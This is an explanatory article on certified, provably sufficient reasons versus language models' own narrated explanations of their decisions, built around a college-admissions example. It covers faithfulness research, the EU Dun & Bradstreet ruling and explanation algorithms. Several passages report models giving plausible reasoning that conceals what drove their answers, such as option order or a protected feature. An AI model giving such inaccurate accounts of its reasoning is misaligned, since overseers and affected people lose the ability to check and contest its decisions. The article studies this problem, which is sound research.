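# Certified reasons and narrated reasons in explanations of AI decisions

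## Two ways to answer why an AI system decided as it did

Current research offers two ways to explain why an AI system returned one result rather than another in a particular case. A *certified reason* is a set of facts about the case, together with a proof that those facts guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are. A *narrated reason* is the system's own account in words, which it may write before, with or after the decision. Certified reasons come from logic and automated reasoning. Narrated reasons arrived with language models, the programs behind chatbots, and are what most users get when they ask such a program for its reasons.

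A certified reason is guaranteed to be true, but producing one requires a mathematical description of the system that made the decision. A narrated reason takes very little effort to produce and is easy to read, but the way it is produced doesn't guarantee that it is true. This suggests using certified reasons to check narrated ones, and perhaps to train language models to give true reasons in the first place.

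### A rule for admitting students

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes an imaginary college that decides on applicants from five yes-or-no facts. One applicant is Susan, and another differs from her only in having lower grades.

| | Fact about the applicant | Susan | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | passed the entrance exam | yes | yes |
| F | is applying for the first time | yes | yes |
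| G | has high grades | yes | no |
| W | has work experience | no | no |
| R | comes from a rich hometown | yes | yes |

The college admits an applicant if E and (not F or G or W or R). Every applicant must pass the exam and have at least one of four things: an earlier application, high grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan has two of the four and the second applicant has one. The college admits both.

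This rule is a *classifier*, a function that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "admit" or "refuse". The five facts are its *features*. A complete set of values, such as Susan's column in the table, is an *instance*, and the label the classifier returns for it is the *decision*. Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, of which the rule admits 15. The 32 combinations make up the *feature space*, the set of cases a proof has to cover.

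Classifiers in use are seldom one-line formulas. Darwiche and Hirth obtained a similar rule, without the hometown clause, by translating a Bayesian network, a model that computes with probabilities. The resulting formula gives the same decision as the network for every possible applicant, so anything proved about the formula is also true of the network.

The hometown is a *protected feature*, meaning one that the college ought not to use, like gender or ethnicity.

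### Why did the college admit Susan?

One certified answer is that she passed the exam and has high grades. We can prove this by keeping those two facts fixed and varying the other three, which are first application, work experience and hometown. There are eight combinations, and the rule's output is "admit" for all of them. Neither fact can be left out of this answer, because high grades without the exam never lead to admission, and the exam alone is not enough for a first-time applicant with low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown.

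An equally valid certified answer is that Susan passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has more support than it needs, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. The system would still admit her without the support of her grades or her hometown, as long as she had the other.

The only reason for the second applicant's admission is the exam combined with the hometown, so the same person from a modest hometown would have been refused. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. By that test the second applicant's admission is biased and Susan's is not, although the same rule produced both.

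A narrated answer comes about differently. Suppose the college gives the files to a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Many such models write out some working, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. For Susan, it might read: "She passed the exam. She has not applied before and has no work experience, but her grades are high, so she qualifies." If the model gives its decision first and someone later asks for its reasons, the reply is an *after-the-fact explanation*, such as "I admitted Susan because of her strong academic record."

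Both of these invented replies could be true, and both roughly match the first of Susan's certified reasons. But a model that favoured applicants from rich towns could produce exactly the same words. Anyone can run through the eight cases of the college's rule, but the language model has no such one-line formula, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the grades or the hometown influenced the verdict.

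### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the decision, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing a reader finds it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing the two is dangerous. They pointed to systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations by people, writes the explanations. Such a component learns to produce the kind of reasons people accept, but its training does nothing to tie those reasons to the decision.

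The second applicant shows how much the two qualities can differ. "She passed the exam and brings the promise of a first-time applicant" is a pleasant sentence that few readers would question. Under the college's rule, it is wrong in two ways, because a first application never helps anyone and the sentence leaves out her hometown, which made the difference. Leaving out a factor that the decision depended on is an *omission*. A college would be embarrassed to print the faithful version, "She passed the exam and comes from a rich town."

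Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may give a wrong answer and still report accurately how it got there. A convincing account of a process that never took place is more worrying. The paper cites two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that language models lean towards plausible explanations because of their training. The models learn from a huge range of human writing, and further training on human feedback equips them to imitate the way people reason aloud. The researchers suspect that demand for friendly interfaces pushes in the same direction, possibly at the expense of faithfulness, but they don't measure these effects. They make a stronger practical point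 that nobody has the true reasons available when scoring a model's stated ones. Certified reasons are of interest here because one can compute the true reasons for a decision by a classifier like the college's.

Narrated reasons can still be useful. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model studied, and for the best of them they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They therefore contain real information about how the models decide, but an explanation can still omit the factor a particular applicant would most want to know about.

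### Naming the cause and depending on the text

A reasoning trace may be called "faithful" because it identifies what determined the decision, or because the answer depends on the written reasoning, so that a different text would have led to a different answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, sort earlier studies partly by this distinction, separating those that test whether the final answer relies on the trace from those that test whether the trace discloses the influential parts of the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat both as conditions of a faithful explanation, calling reliance on the text *causal dependence* and disclosure *completeness*. They require a trace to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how these work together, but not to spell out every internal computation.

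*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple picture of whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. In the good case, information from the prompt reaches the answer through that reasoning. In the bad case, it goes directly from the prompt to the answer, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer, however sensible it looks.

Either property can be present without the other. Suppose the words "rich hometown" in Susan's file push a model towards a favourable write-up that mentions only her exam and her grades. The model then bases its verdict on that text, and would refuse her if the sentence on grades were deleted. The verdict depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning conceals the influence of her hometown. Suppose instead that a model has already reached its verdict from her exam and grades when it starts writing, and then gives them as its grounds. This account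 is true, even though editing it would not change the verdict.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning a model produces after its conclusion is settled may still be faithful, and that reasoning that shapes the answer may be unfaithful, although it has fewer ways of going wrong. They also warn that a reasoning trace that comes before the answer did not necessarily cause it, because the conclusion may have been inevitable from the start. A trace can therefore be an after-the-fact explanation even when it appears first.

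A certified reason links the facts in the file to the decision, so it can help answer only one of these questions, whether an account names the right facts. It does not show what role any text in between played.

### Two short histories

The modern work on certified reasons began in 2018. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, asked which smallest subset of features, once fixed, makes the rest irrelevant to the decision. They called the answer a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic, and illustrated the paper with an earlier, four-feature version of the admissions example. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (formally published in 2019), reached the same idea through *abduction*, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Their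 method works for any model that can be written as a set of logical or arithmetical constraints, and they tried it on neural networks. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. Darwiche and Hirth call the same thing a *sufficient reason*, which is the plainest of the three names.

Narrated reasons took their present form in 2022, in work intended to improve models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, large models write such steps themselves and solve more problems. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best result at the time on a standard set of mathematical word problems. Wei and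 colleagues treated explanation as a side benefit. They called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but conceded in the same sentence that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

Evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its computation followed within about a year. Turpin and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments Barez and colleagues summarise, found that models swayed by the order of multiple-choice options never mentioned the order in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written reasoning varied greatly from task to task. Researchers have continued to treat the reasoning as accurate anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the latest from June 2025, by what they claimed about it. In 21.7%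 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The exact share is uncertain because a language model did the sorting, but the practice is clearly not rare.

### Where the law requires reasons

In the European Union, a person may have a legal right to reasons under the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU Court of Justice considered what that right contains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her pointed to very good credit standing, and the Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue. The Court of Justice held that someone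 subject to such an automated decision may demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can contest the outcome. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, but the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Trade secrets do not cancel the right. The company must show the allegedly protected material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The judgment concerned credit scoring, and the Court did not consider logical proofs or chatbots. Still, an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" must be faithful, and on a natural reading a fluent account of some other procedure would not qualify. The explanation must also be intelligible, so a proof over the whole feature space would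 probably be no more acceptable than a formula, but an applicant could understand and dispute the proof's conclusion, "you passed the exam and come from a rich hometown".

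## How a provably sufficient reason is defined and computed

Going through eight cases by hand was enough to prove that Susan's exam and grades guarantee her admission. The general definition asks for the same guarantee from any classifier, however many features it has. Let v be the instance, here Susan's file, and let κ(v) be the classifier's decision on it. A set X of features is *sufficient* for the decision if:

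> for every case u in the feature space, if u matches v on every feature in X, then κ(u) = κ(v).

Susan's five features form 32 possible sets. The 12 sufficient ones contain E (the exam) and at least one of G (high grades) and R (the rich hometown). One of them is {E, F, G}: "She passed the exam, is applying for the first time and has high grades." These facts guarantee admission, but E and G would guarantee it without F, so F is *padding*. To exclude padding, the definition of a *sufficient reason* requires a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. Susan's only sufficient reasons are {E, G} and {E, R}.

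Logicians call such a set minimal, even though a shorter sufficient set may exist. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that recognises Cattleya orchids by four features. For a plant with all four, one sufficient reason is that it has fragrant flowers and is sympodial (it grows by side shoots). Another is that it has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial. The second reason is longer but still minimal, because removing any of its three features would make it insufficient.

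The path a decision tree follows to an answer is always a sufficient set, but it can contain many unnecessary conditions, even though people often consider trees self-explanatory because the path is easy to read. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a tree for tic-tac-toe boards in which one path asks about five squares, although an X in both the top right and bottom right squares determines the answer whatever the other three contain. It also describes a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. That tree asks about symptoms such as vomiting and a stiff neck, but being over five years old and living in a rural area is sufficient for the diagnosis without any of them. Removing the unnecessary conditions exposed this fault, which would have been easy to miss on the full path.

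### Why three names mean the same thing

The terms prime-implicant explanation, abductive explanation and sufficient reason come from different starting points. In logic, an *implicant* of a formula is a combination of facts that guarantees the formula, and it is *prime* if one can't drop any fact from it. The college's rule for admission has four prime implicants:

- E and not F
- E and G
- E and W
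- E and R

Susan's file matches the second and fourth prime implicants, which are her two sufficient reasons. A prime-implicant explanation, as Shih and colleagues defined it, is in effect a prime implicant that the instance matches.

When the problem is framed as abduction, the observation to explain is "admit", the background theory is the classifier written as constraints, and the hypotheses are Susan's five facts. An explanation is a minimal set of hypotheses that, given the theory, entails the observation. A set of facts entails the decision when every case with those facts gets that decision, which is also the definition of sufficiency.

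The same definition covers refusals. The rule refuses a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown. The only sufficient reason for this refusal is {F, G, W, R}, which is every fact except the exam, because passing the exam can't contribute to a refusal.

One term in this literature, "necessary reason", has changed its meaning. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used it for a decision's only sufficient reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses it for what most other researchers call a contrastive explanation, a set of facts whose change would change the decision.

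### Proof by a search that fails

Eight cases are easy to list. If a proposed reason leaves 100 yes-or-no features open, there are over a million trillion trillion. Programs therefore prove sufficiency indirectly, by looking for a counterexample. They use a *solver*, which takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or establishes that no such values exist. To test a set X, the program gives the solver two demands:

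1. The case has the instance's values on every feature in X.
2. The classifier's decision on the case differs from κ(v).

If the solver finds such a case, X is not sufficient, and the case is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no such case exists, its search proves that X is sufficient.

For Susan, the second demand is that the college refuse the applicant. Under the rule, this happens if the applicant either failed the exam or is a first-timer with low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown. Fixing E rules out the first case and fixing G rules out the second, so {E, G} has no counterexample. Fixing E alone leaves the second case open, and the solver returns a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has low grades, no work experience and a modest hometown.

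The argument for {E, G} took two steps instead of eight because each contradiction ruled out many cases at once. Solvers do this on a much larger scale. When a line of search fails, they derive a new constraint that keeps them from repeating the failure elsewhere. According to Marques-Silva, solvers for true-or-false constraints routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. Success isn't guaranteed, because the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method may take exponentially long on some inputs. Large neural networks are still very hard to handle in practice.

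### Removing one feature at a time

A single check tells us whether a given set is sufficient. To find a sufficient reason, the simplest method starts from the whole file and tries to leave out each feature in turn:

```
X ← all the features
for each feature i, in some chosen order:
    ask the solver for a case that
        has the instance's values on X without i, and
        gets a different decision
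    if there is no such case:
        remove i from X
return X
```

This is the deletion algorithm in the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. It makes one solver check per feature, so five for Susan and 100 for a classifier with 100 features. Testing every possible set would take 32 checks for Susan and 2¹⁰⁰ for the larger classifier. The idea is much older than explainable AI. Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work and mentions that some authors find it implicit in 19th-century writings.

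One pass is enough because removing later features never makes a feature kept earlier unnecessary. This follows from sufficiency being *monotone*, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so removing features from an insufficient set leaves it insufficient. Suppose the algorithm keeps G because X without G is not sufficient. X can only shrink after that, so removing G later would also leave an insufficient set. The features that remain at the end are therefore all indispensable, and X has been sufficient throughout. The classifier itself need not be monotone, so the argument holds even if a college prefers low grades in some combinations.

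Looser definitions can lose this property. Suppose a set of facts only had to lead to admission in a large enough share of cases. With nothing fixed, the college admits 15 of the 32 possible applicants, or 47%. If we fix the fact that Susan is applying for the first time, it admits 7 of 16, or 44%, so adding a true fact about her lowers the share. Marques-Silva lists this failure of monotonicity as a difficulty for probabilistic versions of these explanations, because removing features one at a time no longer guarantees a minimal set.

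The table shows two runs of the algorithm on Susan's file, which differ only in whether it tries to drop the hometown or the grades first.

| Step | First order: set tested | Outcome | Second order: set tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | without F: {E, G, W, R} | sufficient, drop F | without F: {E, G, W, R} | sufficient, drop F |
| 2 | without W: {E, G, R} | sufficient, drop W | without W: {E, G, R} | sufficient, drop W |
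| 3 | without R: {E, G} | sufficient, drop R | without G: {E, R} | sufficient, drop G |
| 4 | without G: {E} | counterexample, keep G | without R: {E} | counterexample, keep R |
| 5 | without E: {G} | counterexample, keep E | without E: {R} | counterexample, keep E |
| Result | {E, G} | | {E, R} | |

Both results are correct, and both come with a proof. The first lists Susan's exam and grades as the reason she was admitted, and the second lists her exam and hometown. Susan and the college are the same in both runs, so only the order in which features are tested determines whether the protected feature appears in the report. A college that would rather not mention hometowns can simply test R for removal first. The hometown will then appear only for applicants whose other features aren't enough to guarantee admission.

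Putting R first shows in a single check whether R is a *necessary feature*, meaning one that appears in every sufficient reason. R is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient for the decision. For Susan, E is necessary and R is not, while both are necessary for the second applicant, who has low grades. Darwiche and Hirth use the same idea to detect bias. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

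It is harder to find out whether R is a *relevant feature*, one that occurs in at least one sufficient reason. For Susan, trying to drop R last produces a sufficient reason that contains it, but this doesn't always work. Imagine another college that admits anyone with high grades, and also anyone who has both work experience and a rich hometown. For an applicant with all three, the sufficient reasons are {G} and {W, R}. If the algorithm tries W first, it drops W, then has to keep G, and finally drops R. The result omits R, even though R is relevant and was tried last. Marques-Silva gives results showing that for neural networks and for random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), deciding whether a feature is relevant belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder than the solver checks. For a single decision tree, it can be decided quickly.

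### What would have to change

Someone whom the college has refused is likely to ask what would have made the difference. A set Y of features answers this if the decision can change when only the features in Y do:

> there is a case u in the feature space that has the same values as v on all the features outside Y, and κ(u) ≠ κ(v).

A *contrastive explanation* is a set of this kind from which no feature can be dropped. Susan has two. One is {E}, because failing the exam would be enough to lose her the place. The other is {G, R}, because if she still passed the exam, she would have to lack both high grades and a rich hometown to lose it.

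Neither {G} nor {R} is a contrastive explanation by itself, because changing only the grades or only the hometown leaves the college's decision the same. Someone who tested the rule by changing one fact at a time might conclude that neither counted. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give an abstract example, (x or y) and z. When all three are true, the formula stays true if either x or y becomes false, but not if both do. When a decision is overdetermined in this way, testing single changes misses its causes, but a contrastive explanation can name features that have to change together.

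The EU Court of Justice thought that telling customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might satisfy the duty to explain a credit score. A contrastive explanation gives similar information, but it names only the features to change, not their new values. This omission doesn't matter for yes-or-no features, which can change in only one way, but it does for features with more than two values. Darwiche and Ji describe a classifier that rejects an applicant with a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The average and the essay form a contrastive explanation, and the decision is reversed if the average rises to high and the applicant passes the essay. If the applicant passes the essay but the average falls to low, both features have also changed, but the applicant is still rejected.

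Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. To guarantee Susan's admission, a set of facts must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in one of them could change, and the decision could change with them. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a *hitting set* of that collection. Susan's contrastive explanations are {E} and {G, R}. A hitting set must contain E and either G or R, so the minimal hitting sets are {E, G} and {E, R}, which are her two sufficient reasons. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {E, G} and {E, R} are {E} and {G, R}, her contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this duality holds for every decision.

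The proof is short because it builds on a result from the 1980s by Raymond Reiter, who studied how to diagnose faulty systems. Susan's five facts contradict the statement "the college refuses her". A sufficient reason is a minimal set of her facts that still contradicts that statement. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of her facts whose withdrawal removes the contradiction. Software for analysing contradictory constraints already existed, and the theorem meant that it could also be used to compute explanations.

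One use of it is to list every explanation of both kinds. The program proposes a set of features to set free and checks whether the decision can change. If it can, the program shrinks the free set to a contrastive explanation. If it can't, it shrinks the fixed set to a sufficient reason. Either way it records the result as a constraint on later proposals. For Susan, the search could go like this:

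1. Free nothing. The decision stands, and shrinking the fixed features gives {E, G}. Every later proposal must free E or G.
2. Free G. The decision stands, and shrinking gives {E, R}. Every later proposal must also free E or R.
3. Free E. The decision can change, so {E} is a contrastive explanation. Later proposals must keep E fixed.
4. Free G and R, the only option left. The decision can change, and neither feature is enough alone, so {G, R} is the other contrastive explanation.

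After the fourth step no proposal satisfies all the constraints, which proves that the list is complete.

The duality also helps find the shortest sufficient reason, which the deletion algorithm may miss. Ignatiev and colleagues already used hitting sets for this in 2018. Their program selects the smallest set of features that blocks all the counterexamples found so far, and the solver tests whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a new counterexample and the program selects again. The first set to pass is a shortest sufficient reason. The number of checks grows exponentially in the worst case, so most programs instead compute a reason with no unnecessary features, even though a shorter one may exist.

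### All the reasons for one decision

Since one sufficient reason may conceal another, Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, that is, all of them joined by "or". Susan's is:

> (E and G) or (E and R), which is the same as E and (G or R).

The second form shows that the exam is necessary, while the grades and the hometown are relevant but interchangeable. The first application and the missing work experience don't appear in it. Each of its two requirements, E and (G or R), is also one of Susan's contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji proved that one can always read contrastive explanations off the complete reason in this way.

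The complete reason is narrower than the college's rule, covering only 12 of the 15 kinds of applicant whom the college admits. The other three passed the exam but have low grades and a modest hometown, and got in through work experience, an earlier application or both. Susan was also admitted, but none of them shares with her a set of facts that is sufficient for admission.

The complete reason is easy to find for a rule like the college's, which lists requirements that each offer some alternatives. Darwiche and Marquis showed that it is enough to cross out the alternatives the applicant doesn't meet. In "E and (not F or G or W or R)", Susan doesn't meet "not F" or W, which leaves "E and (G or R)".

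Other forms of rule need more care. For example, a classifier might return yes for "X and Z" and also for "Y and not Z", in a case where X, Y and Z are all true. Crossing out "not Z" eliminates "Y and not Z" and leaves {X, Z} as the only reason. But {X, Y} is also sufficient, because when X and Y are true the classifier returns yes whether or not Z is true. The method of Darwiche and Hirth therefore adds "X and Y" to the rule first, then crosses out what the case doesn't meet. They note that the earlier algorithm by Shih and colleagues could miss such reasons, which matters if the missed reason is the only one that includes a protected feature, or the only one that doesn't.

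Once a classifier is in the form of a suitable logical circuit, the two operations take time proportional to the circuit's size. Obtaining the circuit is harder. Shih and colleagues proved that translating even a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest probabilistic kinds, into the type of diagram they use is NP-hard. The solver-based methods avoid this translation but must search for the reasons one at a time.

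That search can become hopeless, because the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Audemard and colleagues proved that this happens even for very shallow decision trees. Their formula implies that a tree over 63 features can test at most six of them in any case and still have at least 431,439 sufficient reasons for every decision. In a tree they trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the decision for one image had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, and the two shown in the paper differ in many pixels. Nobody could read such a list, and reading one reason from it would reveal little about the rest.

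A decision tree's decision has far fewer contrastive explanations than sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva describes a simple way to find all the contrastive explanations, which is to list, for each path that ends in a different decision, the features on which the instance departs from the path, and then discard any list that contains another. There are at most as many of these explanations as there are such paths. By the duality, a feature is relevant if it occurs in any remaining list, and necessary if it forms a list by itself. One can therefore identify every pixel that occurs in some sufficient reason for the MNIST decision without writing out half a trillion reasons.

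Audemard and colleagues also propose scoring each feature by how often it occurs among the sufficient reasons. They found these scores practical to compute in many cases. For Susan, the exam scores 100%, and her grades and hometown score 50% each. The scores fit on one line even for a large classifier, but they do not show that her grades and her hometown could replace each other.

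## What the proof covers and how large a model it can reach

The proof that {E, G} guarantees Susan's admission is about a formula and covers 32 combinations of five facts. It applies to the college's real decisions only if the formula matches the system the college runs, the 32 combinations are the right cases to consider, and the program that searched them works correctly. These conditions are easy to confirm for a one-line rule, but each can fail with a trained model, and the search may also take too long to finish.

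The formula matches the system least closely in methods that train a simpler model to imitate a complex one, then compute sufficient reasons for the simpler model's decisions. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the guarantee then doesn't necessarily hold for the original model.

### Which cases count as possible

The standard definition lets every feature vary independently, but real features are often connected. Suppose local schools give high grades only to students who have passed the entrance exam. Then eight of the 32 combinations, those with high grades and a failed exam, cannot occur. In the other 24, high grades alone guarantee admission, so Susan's sufficient reasons become {G} and {E, R}, and the exam is no longer a necessary feature. Her contrastive explanation {E} also becomes {E, G}, because she could not have failed the exam and kept her high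 grades.

Only the list of possible applicants has changed, not the college's rule or Susan's file. Leaving out impossible cases can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so {E, G} still guarantees the decision, but E is now unnecessary. A proof over all combinations therefore tends to cite more than it needs to.

Leaving out cases that can occur is a worse mistake, because the guarantee may then be false. This is a risk for methods that compute reasons from a sample of a model's past decisions. Marques-Silva includes these methods in his 2026 overview because they require no knowledge of the model's internals, but notes that they have drawbacks. If the college's records contained no refusal of anyone who had passed the exam, {E} would be sufficient over the records, but the first such refusal would show that {E} is not sufficient in general.

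### A dispute over wrong explanations

The software library PyXAI computes sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for decision trees and for models built from many trees. Its developers include Audemard and Marquis, whose work on decision trees and on complete reasons appeared above. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* that PyXAI gave wrong explanations on most of the datasets they examined. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, accepting one charge and disputing most of the rest.

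The fault the developers accepted was that PyXAI applied the wrong rule to tied votes, when equal numbers of a random forest's trees voted yes and no. It was in effect proving things about a slightly different forest, so some of its explanations were incorrect for the real one. The developers fixed this and said that such cases don't look frequent in practice and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

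Most of the other discrepancies, they argued, came from a difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues define an explanation as a set of features that keep the values they have in the instance, as the previous section did. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "older than 5". The developers illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a patient can have a certain medication. It answers yes in two situations:

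- The patient is older than 5 and not older than 30.
- The patient is older than 5 and has not had a certain vaccine.

If a reason must state fixed values, the only sufficient reason for an unvaccinated patient aged 25 is "the patient is 25", because every 25-year-old gets a yes, vaccinated or not. If a reason can state conditions, there are two sufficient reasons, which are the two lines of the list. By the first definition, the line that mentions the vaccine includes more than is needed, and Huang and colleagues counted such answers as errors.

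The developers argue that conditions are more useful than fixed values. A doctor who knows that children must not take the medication would see nothing wrong with "the patient is 25", but would immediately see from "older than 5" that the model is faulty. Conditions also better explain what would have to change for the decision to be different. With fixed values the answer is "the age", although changing it to 26 would make no difference, while with conditions one answer is that the patient would have to be over 30 and vaccinated, which at least describes something that could happen.

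Conditions can depend on one another. For example, anyone over 30 is also over 5. PyXAI needs a list of these connections, which its developers call a domain theory, to avoid another form of the problem of impossible applicants. They attribute some of the wrong contrastive explanations in the critics' paper to running the program without this list.

The critics were right about the ties. On the definitions, both sides' explanations can be true guarantees, and the critics' own work supports the case for conditions. Three of the four critics also co-wrote *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025), which shows how to compute the most general explanation of a forest's decision, using ranges of values instead of single values. The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to check a stated reason. If a model explained its answer with "because the patient is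 unvaccinated", the vaccine would be a relevant feature under one definition and irrelevant under the other. For yes-or-no facts like Susan's, the two definitions agree, since the only possible condition on such a fact is its value.

### Explainers that come with their own proof

The tie-breaking fault shows that a program can print a false certificate. One remedy is to prove the explainer correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023) using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that known algorithms for explaining *monotonic* classifiers are correct and extracted a working program from the proofs. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the result if everything else stays the same. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extended the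 approach from computing single explanations to listing them, again for monotonic classifiers.

Such a proof removes doubt about the algorithm, but someone must still establish that the classifier is monotonic and that the feature space is right. No comparable proof covers the far more complicated programs that explain neural networks.

### Classifiers that are easy to explain

Monotonic classifiers were a natural place to start because they take little work to check. The college's rule is monotonic because passing the exam, high grades, work experience, a rich hometown and an earlier application can help an applicant but never hurt. To test whether {E, G} is sufficient, we only need to try the weakest applicant who shares those two facts with Susan. This applicant is applying for the first time, has no work experience and comes from a modest hometown. If the college admits this person, it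 admits the other seven as well. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives algorithms that find a sufficient reason in time proportional to the classifier's running time. The algorithms need to run the classifier but don't need access to its internals.

For a decision tree, a program can test whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by checking whether any path to a different decision is compatible with those features' fixed values. This test is quick, so finding one sufficient reason is quick too. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard even for a tree, according to results summarised in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

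A model can be easy to read but hard to analyse. *PyXAI* (2026), a set of slides about the library, lists questions such as which features are irrelevant to a class. These questions are NP-hard even for decision lists, which are plain sequences of if-then rules, as well as for random forests and neural networks.

Even the shortest reason can be found efficiently for *additive* models, which score each feature separately and add up the scores. The college's rule can be written this way, with four points for the exam, one point for each of the other four advantages, and admission at five points. Susan has six points, one more than she needs. The table shows how many points she could lose on each fact if it were free to vary.

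| Fact | Susan's points | Most she could lose |
|---|---|---|
| First-time applicant (F) | 0 | 0 |
| No work experience (W) | 0 | 0 |
| High grades (G) | 1 | 1 |
| Rich hometown (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the exam (E) | 4 | 4 |

We can find a shortest sufficient reason by freeing the facts in order of possible loss, smallest first, until her one spare point is used up. Freeing F and W loses no points, and freeing G can lose one. Freeing R as well could lose a second point, so E and R must stay fixed. Since G and R have the same possible loss, we could have freed R instead of G and kept {E, G}.

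Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, apply this idea to models in which a small neural network computes each feature's score. The largest possible loss is hard to calculate exactly in these models, but only the order of the features is needed. Their program therefore narrows an interval for each feature until no two intervals overlap. A binary search then finds how far down the list the program can go, so the number of further checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

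The guarantee is useful even for models that people consider transparent. Users usually interpret an additive model by looking at a graph of each feature's score. In an example from a credit dataset, a user could conclude from the graphs that one feature alone is enough for a positive result, although small changes in either of two other features can reverse it.

An additive model can't represent *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that allowing interactions among even a small fixed number of features makes finding the shortest reason as hard as it is for neural networks in general. They recover efficient methods when few of the interactions overlap, or when they use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which a feature that contributes to two parts of the score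 may take a different value in each. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail it. In one of their examples, the total is 1 whichever value a free feature takes, so the decision doesn't change. The set still fails the strict test, because the total would fall to −4 if the feature took one value in the first part and another in the second.

### Why the shortest reason is so hard to find

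For a neural network, testing even a single set is NP-hard. The test must determine whether a counterexample exists. Finding one may take a very long search, but anyone can confirm it by running the network once. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to confirm in this way.

A decision has a sufficient reason with at most ten features if there is *some* set of at most ten features such that *every* way of filling in the others leaves the decision unchanged. If someone proposes a set, we can't confirm it by running the network once, because we have to rule out all counterexamples, which is itself a hard problem. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is harder than NP. Deciding whether a short enough reason exists is among the hardest problems in this class.

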